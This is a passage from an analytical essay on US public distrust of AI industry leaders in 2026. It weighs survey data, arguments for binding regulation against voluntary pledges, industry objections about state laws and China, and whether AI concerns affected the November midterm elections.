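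This brought the leaders closer to the view of the 64% of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, but it also gave their critics a new reason for suspicion. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a September lawsuit by chatbot subscribers, who claim that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal deal among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

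A call for regulation won't necessarily earn trust either, because most people under 30 in Verasight's June survey already suspected AI companies of proposing rules for their own benefit. People may disagree about whether an executive who asks for rules is being responsible or self-serving, and voters have few ways to tell.

### Policy or publicity?

Three weeks before the CNBC poll came out, Stewart and Tanner (2026) of the Brookings Institution made a stronger version of Amodei's point in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*. Graduates booed commencement speakers who praised AI in the spring, and technology leaders seem to have responded by talking less about mass layoffs and more about AI helping people at work. Stewart and Tanner argue that these leaders have misunderstood the problem, and that a new message can't fix concerns about AI's real effects on learning, jobs, relationships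 and the environment.

Their argument starts from the idea that every major technology has winners and losers, and that policy does a lot to decide who they are. Many young people think they will be among the losers. If so, what could change their minds is binding protection, for example for workers, for artists whose work companies use to train AI, and for the environment. Stewart and Tanner regard promises such as the electricity pledges as too weak, because voluntary steps are unlikely to deal with the major risks to the public or with the unequal spread of gains and losses. (Microsoft is a donor to Brookings, which says that donations don't influence its researchers' conclusions.)

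The first half of this argument is convincing. Young adults use AI a lot and have still become more worried about it, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the main problem. The second half has less evidence, because Stewart and Tanner don't give an example of a law that restored young people's trust in an industry.

The European Union adopted a general AI law in 2024, and Europeans appear more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a survey for the European Commission, 55% of EU citizens expected AI to affect daily life positively over the next 20 years, while 35% expected the opposite, as Lahiri reports. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 18% of Americans expected a positive effect on their country over ten years, and 39% expected a negative one. This is only a rough test of the law's effect, because the surveys asked different questions and the two places differ in many other ways.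 Two-thirds of Europeans also thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, so the law hasn't removed that fear.

The industry's two main arguments against strict rules are that different laws in every state would be expensive and confusing, and that heavy regulation would help China. On the first, S&P Global (2025) cites a Computer & Communications Industry Association estimate that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion. The association represents technology companies that would benefit from the pause, so the estimate needs independent checking.

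Differing state laws can burden companies, especially small ones with few lawyers. This is an argument for a single set of rules, and it supports a strict federal law as much as a lenient one. It becomes an argument against regulation only if Congress overrides the state laws and puts little in their place.

The argument about China is harder to dismiss, because a country that slows down alone could lose its lead, but it doesn't seem to persuade the public. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Voters may be underestimating the risk from China, but a politician who relies on that argument starts with limited public support.

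### Did distrust affect the midterms?

AI was an issue in the November 2026 elections, but there is no good evidence that distrust of AI leaders changed the results.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report that more than half of voters in NBC's exit polls rated AI and data centers as a "crucial or major factor" in choosing a candidate for Congress. Both work for an AI policy advocacy group. The exit-poll question didn't ask about trust in any executive, and it combined AI with data centers, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about rogue AI would have given the same answer.

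*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a less dramatic result from a September poll, in which 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority. That share was more than double the previous December's but far below the share who named the cost of living. Both results can be true, since people may call many things a major factor when asked about each one but name only a few as priorities.

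It is also unclear which party would gain. Few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, and many told Navigator they trusted neither with AI and data centers. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, much else about his presidency was also unpopular. Nobody can separate the effect of distrust in AI leaders on votes from the effect of anger about prices without more data. That would require figures on how people who distrusted those leaders voted, compared with otherwise similar people who trusted them.

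Politicians have nevertheless responded as if the distrust matters. Van Hollen says the American people, "not a small handful of tech leaders", should decide how AI develops. In his letter, Hickenlooper mentions young people who fear that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), Democrats argue that AI's rapid growth requires action.

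Huang is the first of the nine to face pressure from the new majority. After Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive in November, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company. At a Senate hearing in early December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's powerful AI chips to China. The investigation concerns the company's conduct and its dealings with the Commerce Department, and lawmakers would have had reason to open it regardless of how much young adults trusted him.
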